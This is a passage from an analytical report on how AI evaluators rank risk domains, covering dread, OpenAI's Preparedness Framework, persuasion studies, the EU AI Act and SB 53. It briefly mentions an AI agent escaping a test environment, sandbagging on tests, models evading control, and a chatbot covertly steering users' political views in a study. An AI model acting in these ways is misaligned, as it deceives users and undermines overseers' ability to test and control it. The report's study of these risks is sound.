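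The wording of a question can also affect how much concern people report. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) had participants rate their concern about 12 named AI risk domains and then judge 10 concrete applications matched to those domains. It asked both ways because earlier research had shown that people judge a specific situation differently from an abstract label. An evaluator who cites public concern about "loss of control" should therefore check whether people were reacting to the phrase or to a described event.

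People's estimates can also change in a single evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 attendees' estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe before and after an event at Harvard University. The average rose by 6 percentage points. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, the average rise was 12 points. Before the event, estimates were similar at every level of familiarity, but afterwards people who knew less tended to give higher ones. They may have learned something that better-informed people already knew, or the event may have frightened them, and we cannot tell which from the estimates alone.

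### Whether dread is a bias

Sunstein treats dread as mostly a source of error. It can lead people to rank pandemics and rogue AI above less frightening harms that kill more people, and to keep that ranking after the evidence changes. He wants institutions that restrain policies based on unfounded fears.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein are more sympathetic to the public. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), they write that fears of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational", partly because experts disagreed about the facts and had been wrong before. They also argue that a death count leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as whether the victims accepted the risk, whether those who bear it also benefit, and whether it threatens future generations.

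Some of what looks like dread is a belief about the size of the worst case. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly and put the odds against it at about 2 million to 1 in any year. *Rating the Risks* concludes that this difference may explain all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death rate. The respondents' figures may have been far too high, but a government review also found that the official study had understated its own uncertainty. An evaluator should settle this kind of disagreement in the estimates of deaths and probabilities for the worst cases, because adding extra weight for dread would count the same catastrophe twice.

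People also dread accidents for what they reveal. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, but people took it as a sign that engineers didn't understand reactors well enough to control them. In a study of 78 students, Slovic and colleagues found that a hazard's scores on dread and unknown risk together closely predicted how far people would treat a small accident as a warning (a correlation of 0.92). An AI agent's escape from a test environment is likewise worth taking seriously even if it does no damage, because it is evidence about what later agents might do.

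The evidence that dread tracks consent or concern for future generations is weaker. In the table of correlations, voluntariness had almost no relationship with perceived risk, though 30 hazards are too few to rule out a moderate one. When other researchers let people describe their worries about industrial sites in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations. People may care about consent and future generations once someone raises them, but an evaluator can't assume that a frightening domain scores badly on either.

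If these values deserve weight, the evaluator can score them openly. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope built an index for energy technologies that combined deaths, illness, dread and unknown risk, each with its own weight. The ranking depended on the weights, and the researchers regarded setting them as a political choice that scientists shouldn't make alone.

### From public fear to the evaluators' list

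Evaluators don't necessarily rank risks as the public does. In the original studies, the experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, including dread. But those experts could rely on death statistics for most of the hazards, and nobody has such statistics for AI-assisted pandemics. Expertise offers less protection against bias when people have to rely on judgment. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven missed. If the ranges had been accurate and independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tests. The test shows overconfidence rather than dread, but it is a reason to doubt that evaluators are immune to either.

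Public fear can also reach evaluators through the press and politics. There is good evidence that press coverage and public beliefs are correlated. Researchers counted deaths reported in two American newspapers over a year and compared them with people's estimates of how often 41 causes of death occur. The correlation was about 0.70, and it rose to between 0.85 and 0.89 after controlling for the true death rates. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murder did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on murder as on disease. Slovic and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since editors also print what readers already care about.

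Fear has also changed policy. After Three Mile Island, regulators tightened the rules for nuclear power, and reactors around the world ran less. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that the law often responds to the public's neglect of probability, and the surge in American biodefence spending after the anthrax letters fits that account. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, offer a framework for how social and psychological processes turn risks that experts consider minor into large public concerns.

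Warnings from scientists can start the process. In the 1970s, researchers raised hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. People praised the researchers at first, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

The evidence that dread influences AI evaluators is only circumstantial. The British AI Security Institute depends on government money, and politicians respond to voters, but the institute's published criteria for choosing domains don't mention public concern. If it ranks biological weapons highly, it may share the public's fear or may have reached the same conclusion from better evidence.

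### Ranking the domains with their names hidden

An evaluator can test for dread by ranking the domains without knowing which is which:

1. Someone who takes no part in the ranking writes a card for each domain, listing only possible death tolls and their yearly chances.
2. That person multiplies every death toll by the same secret number and adds a few invented domains. Otherwise, 20 million deaths would give the pandemic away. Using one multiplier keeps the real domains in the same order on both expected harm and worst-case severity.
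3. The evaluators rank the cards. A week or so later, they rank the domains by name, with the same figures in front of them.
4. They compare the two lists and explain every change.

All the cards need the same layout, because small changes in presentation can have large effects. In one experiment, people blamed a set of car faults for about 30% more breakdowns when a diagram showed the faults as two categories instead of one.

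Suppose the evaluators rank the domains A, C, B from the cards but C, A, B from the names. C has 200 expected deaths and A has 500, so they must have counted each death in C as at least 2.5 times as bad as a death in A. They might say that chatbot users chose to ask for advice, while pandemic victims had no choice. That is a legitimate reason, but it also applies to patients in the hospitals that a cyberattack shuts down (domain B). Giving B the same weight raises its score from 100 to 250, which still leaves it last. If the only reason anyone can give is that a pandemic feels worse, the order from the cards should stand.

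A larger team could use a design that Slovic and colleagues suggested, which changes a hazard's name but not its characteristics. Half the evaluators would see C's figures under the heading "AI-assisted pandemic", and half under a duller heading. If the team assigns the headings at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the name. With small groups, though, even a large difference may be due to chance. If 8 out of 10 people rank C first under the pandemic heading and only 4 out of 10 do under the duller one, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six if the name made no difference.

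Hiding the names tests only the final ranking. The people who estimated C's probability knew they were thinking about a pandemic, and dread may have raised their numbers. An evaluator could hide the subject at that stage too, for example by asking how many people per million would spend a month preparing a serious crime, without naming the crime. But this would also hide what the attackers want, which estimators need to know to make a good estimate of how many would try.

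## Checking which likelier harms go untested

An evaluator can keep dread out of a ranking and still leave common harms untested. If the three domains in the example are ranked by worst-case severity, the week of testing goes to the AI-assisted pandemic (domain C), and bad health advice (domain A), which kills 500 people a year, goes untested. Critics make the same complaint about AI policy in general. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also quotes a Washington Post article in which critics accused people worried about human extinction from AI of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe.

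One objection to focusing on the worst case is that it crowds out likelier harms. This could be true of public attention, testing or regulation, and we can infer little about the others from evidence about one. People can worry about two dangers at once, but an evaluator who spends a week testing for one danger can't use that week to test for another.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening text about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants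 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

If existential warnings distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. These are the differences:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
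|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts, though most are small enough to be due to chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, fits the theory, but its p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each one about every harm instead of one per category. The third experiment's results rule out,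 with 95% confidence, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

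So the charge looks wrong about public attention, at least in the short term. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read five headlines, which can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

The experiments are also weak evidence about testing budgets. A participant can raise both ratings, but money and staff assigned to biological weapons tests can't also be used for fraud tests. The participants were members of the public recruited online, whereas testing budgets are set by a small group of developers, officials and donors. That group could neglect immediate harms even if everyone else worried about them.

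### OpenAI's five criteria

There is more direct evidence about testing. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the policy it uses to decide which dangerous abilities to test for before it releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company fully tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from the ability to severe harm.
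2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

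None of these criteria measures how probable the harm is. A risk counts as plausible if there is a path to disaster, however unlikely, so the method is close to ranking by worst-case severity, with the extra conditions that testing is practical and AI makes a difference.

OpenAI kept three domains on its tracked list: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up its own improvement. It put five more on a research list, for risks it wants to understand better before testing them fully. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on tests).

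Persuasion was on OpenAI's old tracked list but is on neither of the new ones. OpenAI said that many of persuasion's risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that they don't fit the criteria. The company now handles them through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion had failed. It was most likely severity, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons supports this reading, because it shows that being hard to measure was not enough to remove a risk from the policy. OpenAI said that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, but it moved them to the research list instead of dropping them.

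### The argument over dropping persuasion

When the policy changed, OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and under the old policy the company would not release a model rated above medium. In Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, warned of a "troubling trend" if companies stop prioritising risks just as their models get closer to them.

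Other critics thought the danger was greater than OpenAI acknowledged. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context. She said persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools to fight AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

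The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The old policy's highest level for persuasion described a model that could persuade people to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz doubts that society could cope with such a model, and argues that a company has to track risks long before they become problems. He is making a worst-case argument for keeping persuasion as a tracked risk, so a severity-based ranking could include or exclude it, depending on whose worst case the evaluator uses.

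An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, however, told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service. The researcher said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can also do good, since chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the revision was meant to shift the company's efforts to safeguards against the most severe risks. This comes close to confirming the charge, because it describes prioritizing severe risks over others. Agarwal added that the policy was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI", so the company may still have studied persuasion elsewhere. But work outside the policy is less binding, because a model that crosses a threshold in a tracked domain can't go on sale until it has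 adequate safeguards, and persuasion no longer has such a threshold.

### What later studies found about persuasion

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much OpenAI gave up. In June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, reported that AI was more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

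The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After practising against the AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which suggests that its advantage came from fitting more factual claims into each conversation. Participants could barely tell when those claims were false.

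In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported a test of persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and, after 3,160 American voters had used it for four weeks, assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

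| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

After five weeks, only a third of the covert chatbot's users had seen it mention basic income. The researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to the site, but 40% of users still never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people seldom start the conversations in which AI is most persuasive.

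The two results are compatible. AI is very persuasive once a conversation starts, but a chatbot that waits for its user to raise a subject starts few conversations. This gives OpenAI's approach some support, because a test before release can measure how persuasive a model is, but only data from actual use can show how often it has the opportunity to persuade anyone.

However, the November study covers only harm from whoever controls a popular assistant secretly steering its users. It does not cover political campaigns or fraudsters who message people first. A small average effect could also matter when an assistant has many users. Among 100 million users, a shift of one percentage point would change a million people's positions, although the interval is also consistent with no change.

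Persuasion can do lasting harm even though its effects on opinion fade, because an election result or a payment stands after people change their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In another of their experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about giving, but the charity already had the money, as a fraudster would.

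Being hard to measure therefore looks like a poor reason to leave persuasion out, since the June experiments measured it well. A lack of severe harm would be a better reason, but the policy would be easier to judge if OpenAI had explained why no plausible influence campaign could do such harm.

### How other developers choose

Other developers explain their choices even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies from 0% to 75% on prioritising the most severe and probable risks. Cohere, which assesses the likelihood and severity of each harm, scored highest on this criterion but lowest overall, at 8%. NVIDIA defines risk as the product of likelihood, severity and how easily people can observe the problem, but doesn't seem to connect this formula to specific scenarios.

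Nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four domains. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover all four domains the reviewers suggested: cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI that automates AI research. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left domains out. None of the 12 committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that weren't already on its list.

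These scores are weaker evidence of crowding out than they look, because the reviewers read only the companies' policies on catastrophic risk, which are supposed to leave out smaller harms. A company could have a large team working on fraud and not mention it in these policies. The scores do show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company considered a more likely harm and rejected it for a good reason, or never considered it.

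### Fraud, sexual images and vulnerable users

Fraud can cause large total losses without meeting a high severity threshold. Experts in the MIT survey wrote that losses from fraud and cyberattacks involving AI already exceeded $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would take ten years to reach $200 billion, roughly the minimum that OpenAI counts as severe. A single $200 billion disaster would need a 10% chance of happening each year to have the same expected loss, so a ranking by expected harm would place these yearly losses above almost any rare financial catastrophe of that size.

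That comparison assumes all the losses happened because of AI. If criminals would have stolen four-fifths of the money anyway, AI's share is $4 billion a year, and a $200 billion disaster with a 2% yearly chance would have the same expected loss. An evaluator therefore needs an estimate of the losses AI added.

Some evaluators do look at fraud. Meta's policy lists widespread economic damage from large-scale scams among its catastrophic outcomes, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Criminal misuse is one of the British AI Security Institute's six domains. Meta's example also shows that a company can include a common harm in a severity-based policy by adding up many small losses instead of looking for one large event.

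Sexual images made without consent rarely lead to deaths, so in a ranking that counts only deaths they score close to zero on both expected harm and worst-case severity. Switching criteria wouldn't help, and the evaluator would need a measure that includes humiliation, fear and loss of privacy, as some of the columns in the MIT survey's scale do.

OpenAI helps run C2PA, a coalition that develops ways to record where digital content came from, and has supported state bills on the subject. This can help people recognise a faked political video, but it does much less for the victim of a faked sexual image, who may suffer even if every viewer knows it is fake. Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of real people addresses that harm more directly.

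Chatbots can also harm vulnerable users, for example by giving dangerous advice to someone in crisis or encouraging a child to depend on them. OpenAI says it continues to study models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, but outside the policy that can block a release. These harms resemble domain A because each incident affects one person or a few, and the total depends on how many people use the product. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could cause many deaths at a rate too low for a small test to detect. If one conversation in 10 million led to a death, a test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one.

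### Regulation

New rules on advanced AI offer mixed evidence on whether worst-case thinking has crowded likelier harms out of regulation. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament objected in 2025 when a draft of the EU's code of practice made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. But a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its existing policy, it had to write a second one to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. That second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers harmful manipulation, including election interference.

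So far the change has had little effect in practice. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and sets three levels of risk for each. For manipulation, it sets no levels and calls its approach "exploratory". It still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The second policy also has a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident, whereas the company's own policy starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. But because the harm must occur in one incident, the second policy would not cover thousands of separate scams that each cost less than $1 billion but $20 billion in total, or 500 separate deaths among people who followed bad advice.

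These laws, some of which put severity first, are only part of the regulation that applies to AI. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the scammer uses a chatbot. The evidence shows that rules written for catastrophes give developers little reason to test for harms that affect people one at a time, but it doesn't show that concern about catastrophe has prevented governments from regulating everyday harms.

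### The case for leaving likelier harms until later

Defenders of worst-case testing argue that common harms show up once people use a model, so its developer can correct them. Other bodies, such as the police, banks and medical regulators, also deal with these harms. After a catastrophe, there may be no chance to try again. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts part of this argument, noting that aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, which isn't possible if the first accident is irreversible or global.

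In the three-domain example, suppose a week of testing before release would halve either the deaths from bad health advice (A) or the chance of a pandemic (C). Testing A would prevent 250 expected deaths in the first year and testing C would prevent 100, so without monitoring after release, A should come first. If monitoring would find the same faults in A within three months, it would prevent about 188 deaths in the remaining nine months, while nothing learned after a pandemic could undo it. Testing C and monitoring A would then prevent about 288 expected deaths, more than the 250 from testing A.

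An evaluator can therefore test for the worst case first and still minimise expected harm. In this example, the evaluator should spend the week testing C as long as monitoring leads to A's faults being fixed within about five months. If nobody monitors A, testing C first prevents only 100 expected deaths, 150 fewer than testing A first.

Developments in cybersecurity also support testing early for severe harms. OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a risk domain in 2025, and its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that its Astra model had reached the highest level of danger. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting its policy by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that had waited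 until its models were used in cyberattacks would have had much less time to prepare safeguards.

The defence is weakest in assuming that likelier harms will be noticed and corrected. Blatant ones often are. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok conspicuously began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. But people won't report subtle manipulation if they can't recognise the false claims. Correction can also come too late for the victim, since a developer can stop its model from making sexual images but can't recall the ones already online. The police can investigate a scam, but they don't usually get to examine a model before its release.

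The charge of crowding out is therefore strongest for testing, especially where nobody monitors for harms after release. Before an evaluator ranks A below C on these grounds, somebody should be responsible for monitoring A, with access to usage data and the authority to make the developer fix any problems they find. If anyone can download a model, the developer can't see how people use it or withdraw the copies, so the tests for common harms have to happen before release too.

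## Combining severity and probability in one ranking

After estimating the severity and probability of each domain's harm and checking both for known errors, an evaluator still has to combine the estimates into a single ranking. The evaluator could rank by expected harm alone, multiplying severity by probability. ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, also describes risk in terms of consequences and likelihood, but it doesn't require multiplying them.

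A severity-first rule filters out every domain whose harm is below a set size, then considers probability only for the remaining domains. A probability-first rule first filters out unlikely harms. An evaluator can also reserve part of the testing time for the worst cases and divide the rest among domains according to their expected harm.

### How the order of the filters changes the result

Suppose a regulator labels a domain "high-risk" if it passes an initial filter and also has at least 150 expected deaths a year. In the three-domain example, the choice of filter determines which domains get the label:

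| Initial filter | Domains that pass it | High-risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | A and C |
| Severity: at least 1,000 deaths | B and C | C |
| Probability: at least 1% a year | A and B | A |

The severity-first and probability-first lists share no domains, although the facts and the final test are the same. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, likewise conclude that the order of the filters matters. It matters when the second step uses expected harm, as it does here, or when the regulator has time to examine only a few of the domains that pass the first. If the regulator used only two fixed cut-offs, at least 1,000 deaths and at least a 1% chance, B alone would pass both, whichever was applied first.

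Severity-first rules have a practical advantage, because estimating probabilities takes a lot of work and a regulator has to do it only for harms that would be severe. Under a probability-first rule, the regulator would need a probability for the AI-assisted pandemic (C) at the start, and that is the hardest number in the example to estimate. Each filter also has a drawback. The severity filter removes bad health advice (A), which has the most expected deaths, and the probability filter removes the only domain that could kill 20 million people.

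### What the EU AI Act means by risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't explain how to combine them. Harm includes damage to health, safety or fundamental rights such as privacy. The Act bans AI systems with unacceptable risk, sets requirements for high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. Many systems count as high-risk because their purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or helping judges interpret the law.

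Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first. It bans the police from using live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The ban has exceptions, but it doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. They add that the list of high-risk uses contains only those with severe effects, and that probability matters later, when a company can show that its own system poses no significant risk. If the Act used expected harm alone, a system with a terrible but very unlikely effect could count as minimal risk.

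A regulator could also justify the facial recognition ban by expected harm, which weakens the ban as evidence for ranking by severity. Identifying everyone who crosses a square intrudes on their privacy every time, so the harm is almost certain. Gasiola and colleagues emphasise that benefits matter too. The Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical purposes, and neither the severity nor the probability of the harm explains that exception.

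Probability may also play a smaller part in the second step than they suggest. The Act lists four conditions for leaving the high-risk category, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission interprets them in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission appears to treat the four as the only ways out, and a company whose system meets one doesn't have to assess separately whether it poses a significant risk. For example, software that extracts information from CVs can leave the category, while software that ranks applicants is high-risk. On this reading, the second step depends on the kind of task and not the chance of harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The rules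 for the listed uses don't apply until December 2027.

### How companies could exploit a loose definition

Companies assess their own systems under the Act, so they have a reason to choose whichever definition of probability gives the lowest number. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A company can do it by choosing what counts as an event. Suppose domain A's 500 deaths a year come from 5 billion conversations. The chance that a given conversation leads to a death is 1 in 10 million, but the chance of at least one death during the year is almost 100%. Both numbers are correct, and a company that reported only the first could call the harm extremely unlikely.

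A company can also lower its probability estimate by collecting little data. If it estimates probability purely from how often something has happened, an event it has never observed gets a probability of zero. After 1,000 conversations without a death, the observed rate is zero, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the true rate in this example. Even with plenty of data, a company could report the low end of its confidence interval when a cautious regulator would use the high end.

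Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it easier to spot an interpretation chosen for convenience. The European Commission's draft guidelines close some other loopholes. A company can't avoid high-risk status for a system just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses. According to the law firm Freshfields, it also can't avoid that status by splitting the system into parts.

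These safeguards affect which systems count as high-risk, but a company with a high-risk system must still judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. A draft European standard, described in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, requires companies to set objective criteria for that judgment. It doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so risk hacking is still possible after classification.

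### Probability in the EU Code and California's SB 53

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, the ones that evaluators test for the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can show compliance by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must estimate the probability and severity of each, and of any other large-scale risks they identify.

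However, the estimates can be in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Developers must also define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and they can choose whether to include probabilities in those tiers. They must consider their estimates when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but no particular probability requires them to stop.

California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish their approach to setting capability thresholds and assessing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to estimate any probabilities. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack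 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. "Foreseeable" and "material" presumably exclude very remote risks, but the law doesn't define a cutoff. A New York bill, the RAISE Act, was stricter about likelihood. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

In the three-domain example, SB 53 would mostly filter by severity. Bad health advice would fail the single-incident test. The pandemic would count if the risk was foreseeable and material. The cyberattack on hospitals and power (B) would count only if the AI carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so this part of the law would not cover an attack by a criminal who used a chatbot for advice.

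The risk tiers in OpenAI's policy for complying with both the Code and SB 53 describe abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The company prioritizes biological tests over other weapons tests because of the "higher potential severity". This resembles a severity-first rule within one domain, although OpenAI also estimates probability. Other developers may do this differently. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that the European rules leave developers considerable discretion, and that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

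### An attempt to rank safety benchmarks

A blog post by a group of AI safety researchers used expected harm to decide which benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, the field needs most. They started with a table from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre, which gave each risk a rough probability and a severity score for its median case. Multiplying the two gave an "expected severity". The researchers then scored how well existing benchmarks covered each risk, from 0 to 10, and calculated:

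need for a new benchmark = expected severity × (10 − coverage)

Five of the results show how the formula works:

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News feeds that hide opposing views | 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power | 65% | 20 | 13 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 16 | 3 | 112 |
| Gradual loss of control | 60% | 50 | 30 | 7 | 90 |
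| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 8 | 45 |

News feeds ranked first, with five times the score of weapons of mass destruction. Both have the same expected severity, so the whole gap comes from the coverage scores, which the researchers admit are subjective. Including coverage is still a good idea, because a new test adds less where good ones already exist.

The severity scores are a bigger weakness. They have no unit, and weapons of mass destruction score only three times as high as one-sided news. If the weapons were 100 times as bad, their severity would be 3,000 and their need score 1,500, far ahead of everything else in the table. Using the median case also leaves out the rare disasters that can account for most of the expected harm in a heavy-tailed domain. The formula also counts a new benchmark as removing all the harm that existing ones don't cover,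 but measuring how one-sided a news feed is doesn't make a company change the feed.

### The three domains under each rule

The next table applies each rule to the three domains, then repeats the ranking with C's probability ten times higher and ten times lower. The severity filter is 1,000 deaths and the probability filter is 1% a year. Domains that pass are ranked by expected harm, ahead of those that fail. For the three rules that use a range of probabilities, C's probability runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and both ends shift tenfold in the repeated rankings. The extinction row multiplies extinction deaths by 10 and assumes that 1 in 1,000 pandemics ends in extinction.

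| Rule | Order | C ten times likelier | C ten times less likely | Survives both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | A, C, B | C, A, B | A, B, C | No |
| Worst case, no numerical cut-off | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A | Yes |
| Worst case, cut-off of 1 in 100,000 | C, B, A | C, B, A | B, A, C | No |
| One percent doctrine | B, A, C | B and C tie, A | B, A, C | No |
| Maximin, if tests prevent all harm | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A | Yes |
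| Minimax regret | C, A, B | C, A, B | A, B, C | No |
| Highest credible probability | C, A, B | C, A, B | A, C, B | No |
| Equal mix of best and worst cases | C, A, B | C, A, B | A, C, B | No |
| Average of the worst 10% of years | C, B, A | C, B, A | B, A, C | No |
| Expected harm with extra weight on extinction | C, A, B | C, A, B | A, B and C tie | No |
| Severity first | C, B, A | C, B, A | B, C, A | No |
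| Probability first | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | Yes |
| 20% reserved for the worst case | A, C, B | C, A, B | A, C, B | No |

Only three of the 13 orders stay the same under both changes, and they do so because their rules make little or no use of C's probability. Maximin and the worst case without a numerical cut-off don't use it at all. The probability-first rule uses it only to exclude C, which would have to be 1,000 times more likely to pass the filter. A stable order is therefore not necessarily a good one, as it may be stable only because the evaluator disregarded evidence.

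Nine of the 13 rules put C first, but that majority doesn't decide the ranking, because many of the rules are different ways of giving extra weight to disasters. The columns that change C's probability are more informative. If C is ten times more likely, 11 rules put it first and another ties it for first, but if it is ten times less likely, only two put it first. For an evaluator who can't choose between the rules, better evidence about C's probability would do more to settle the ranking than another argument about which rule is right.

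### Splitting 100 days of testing

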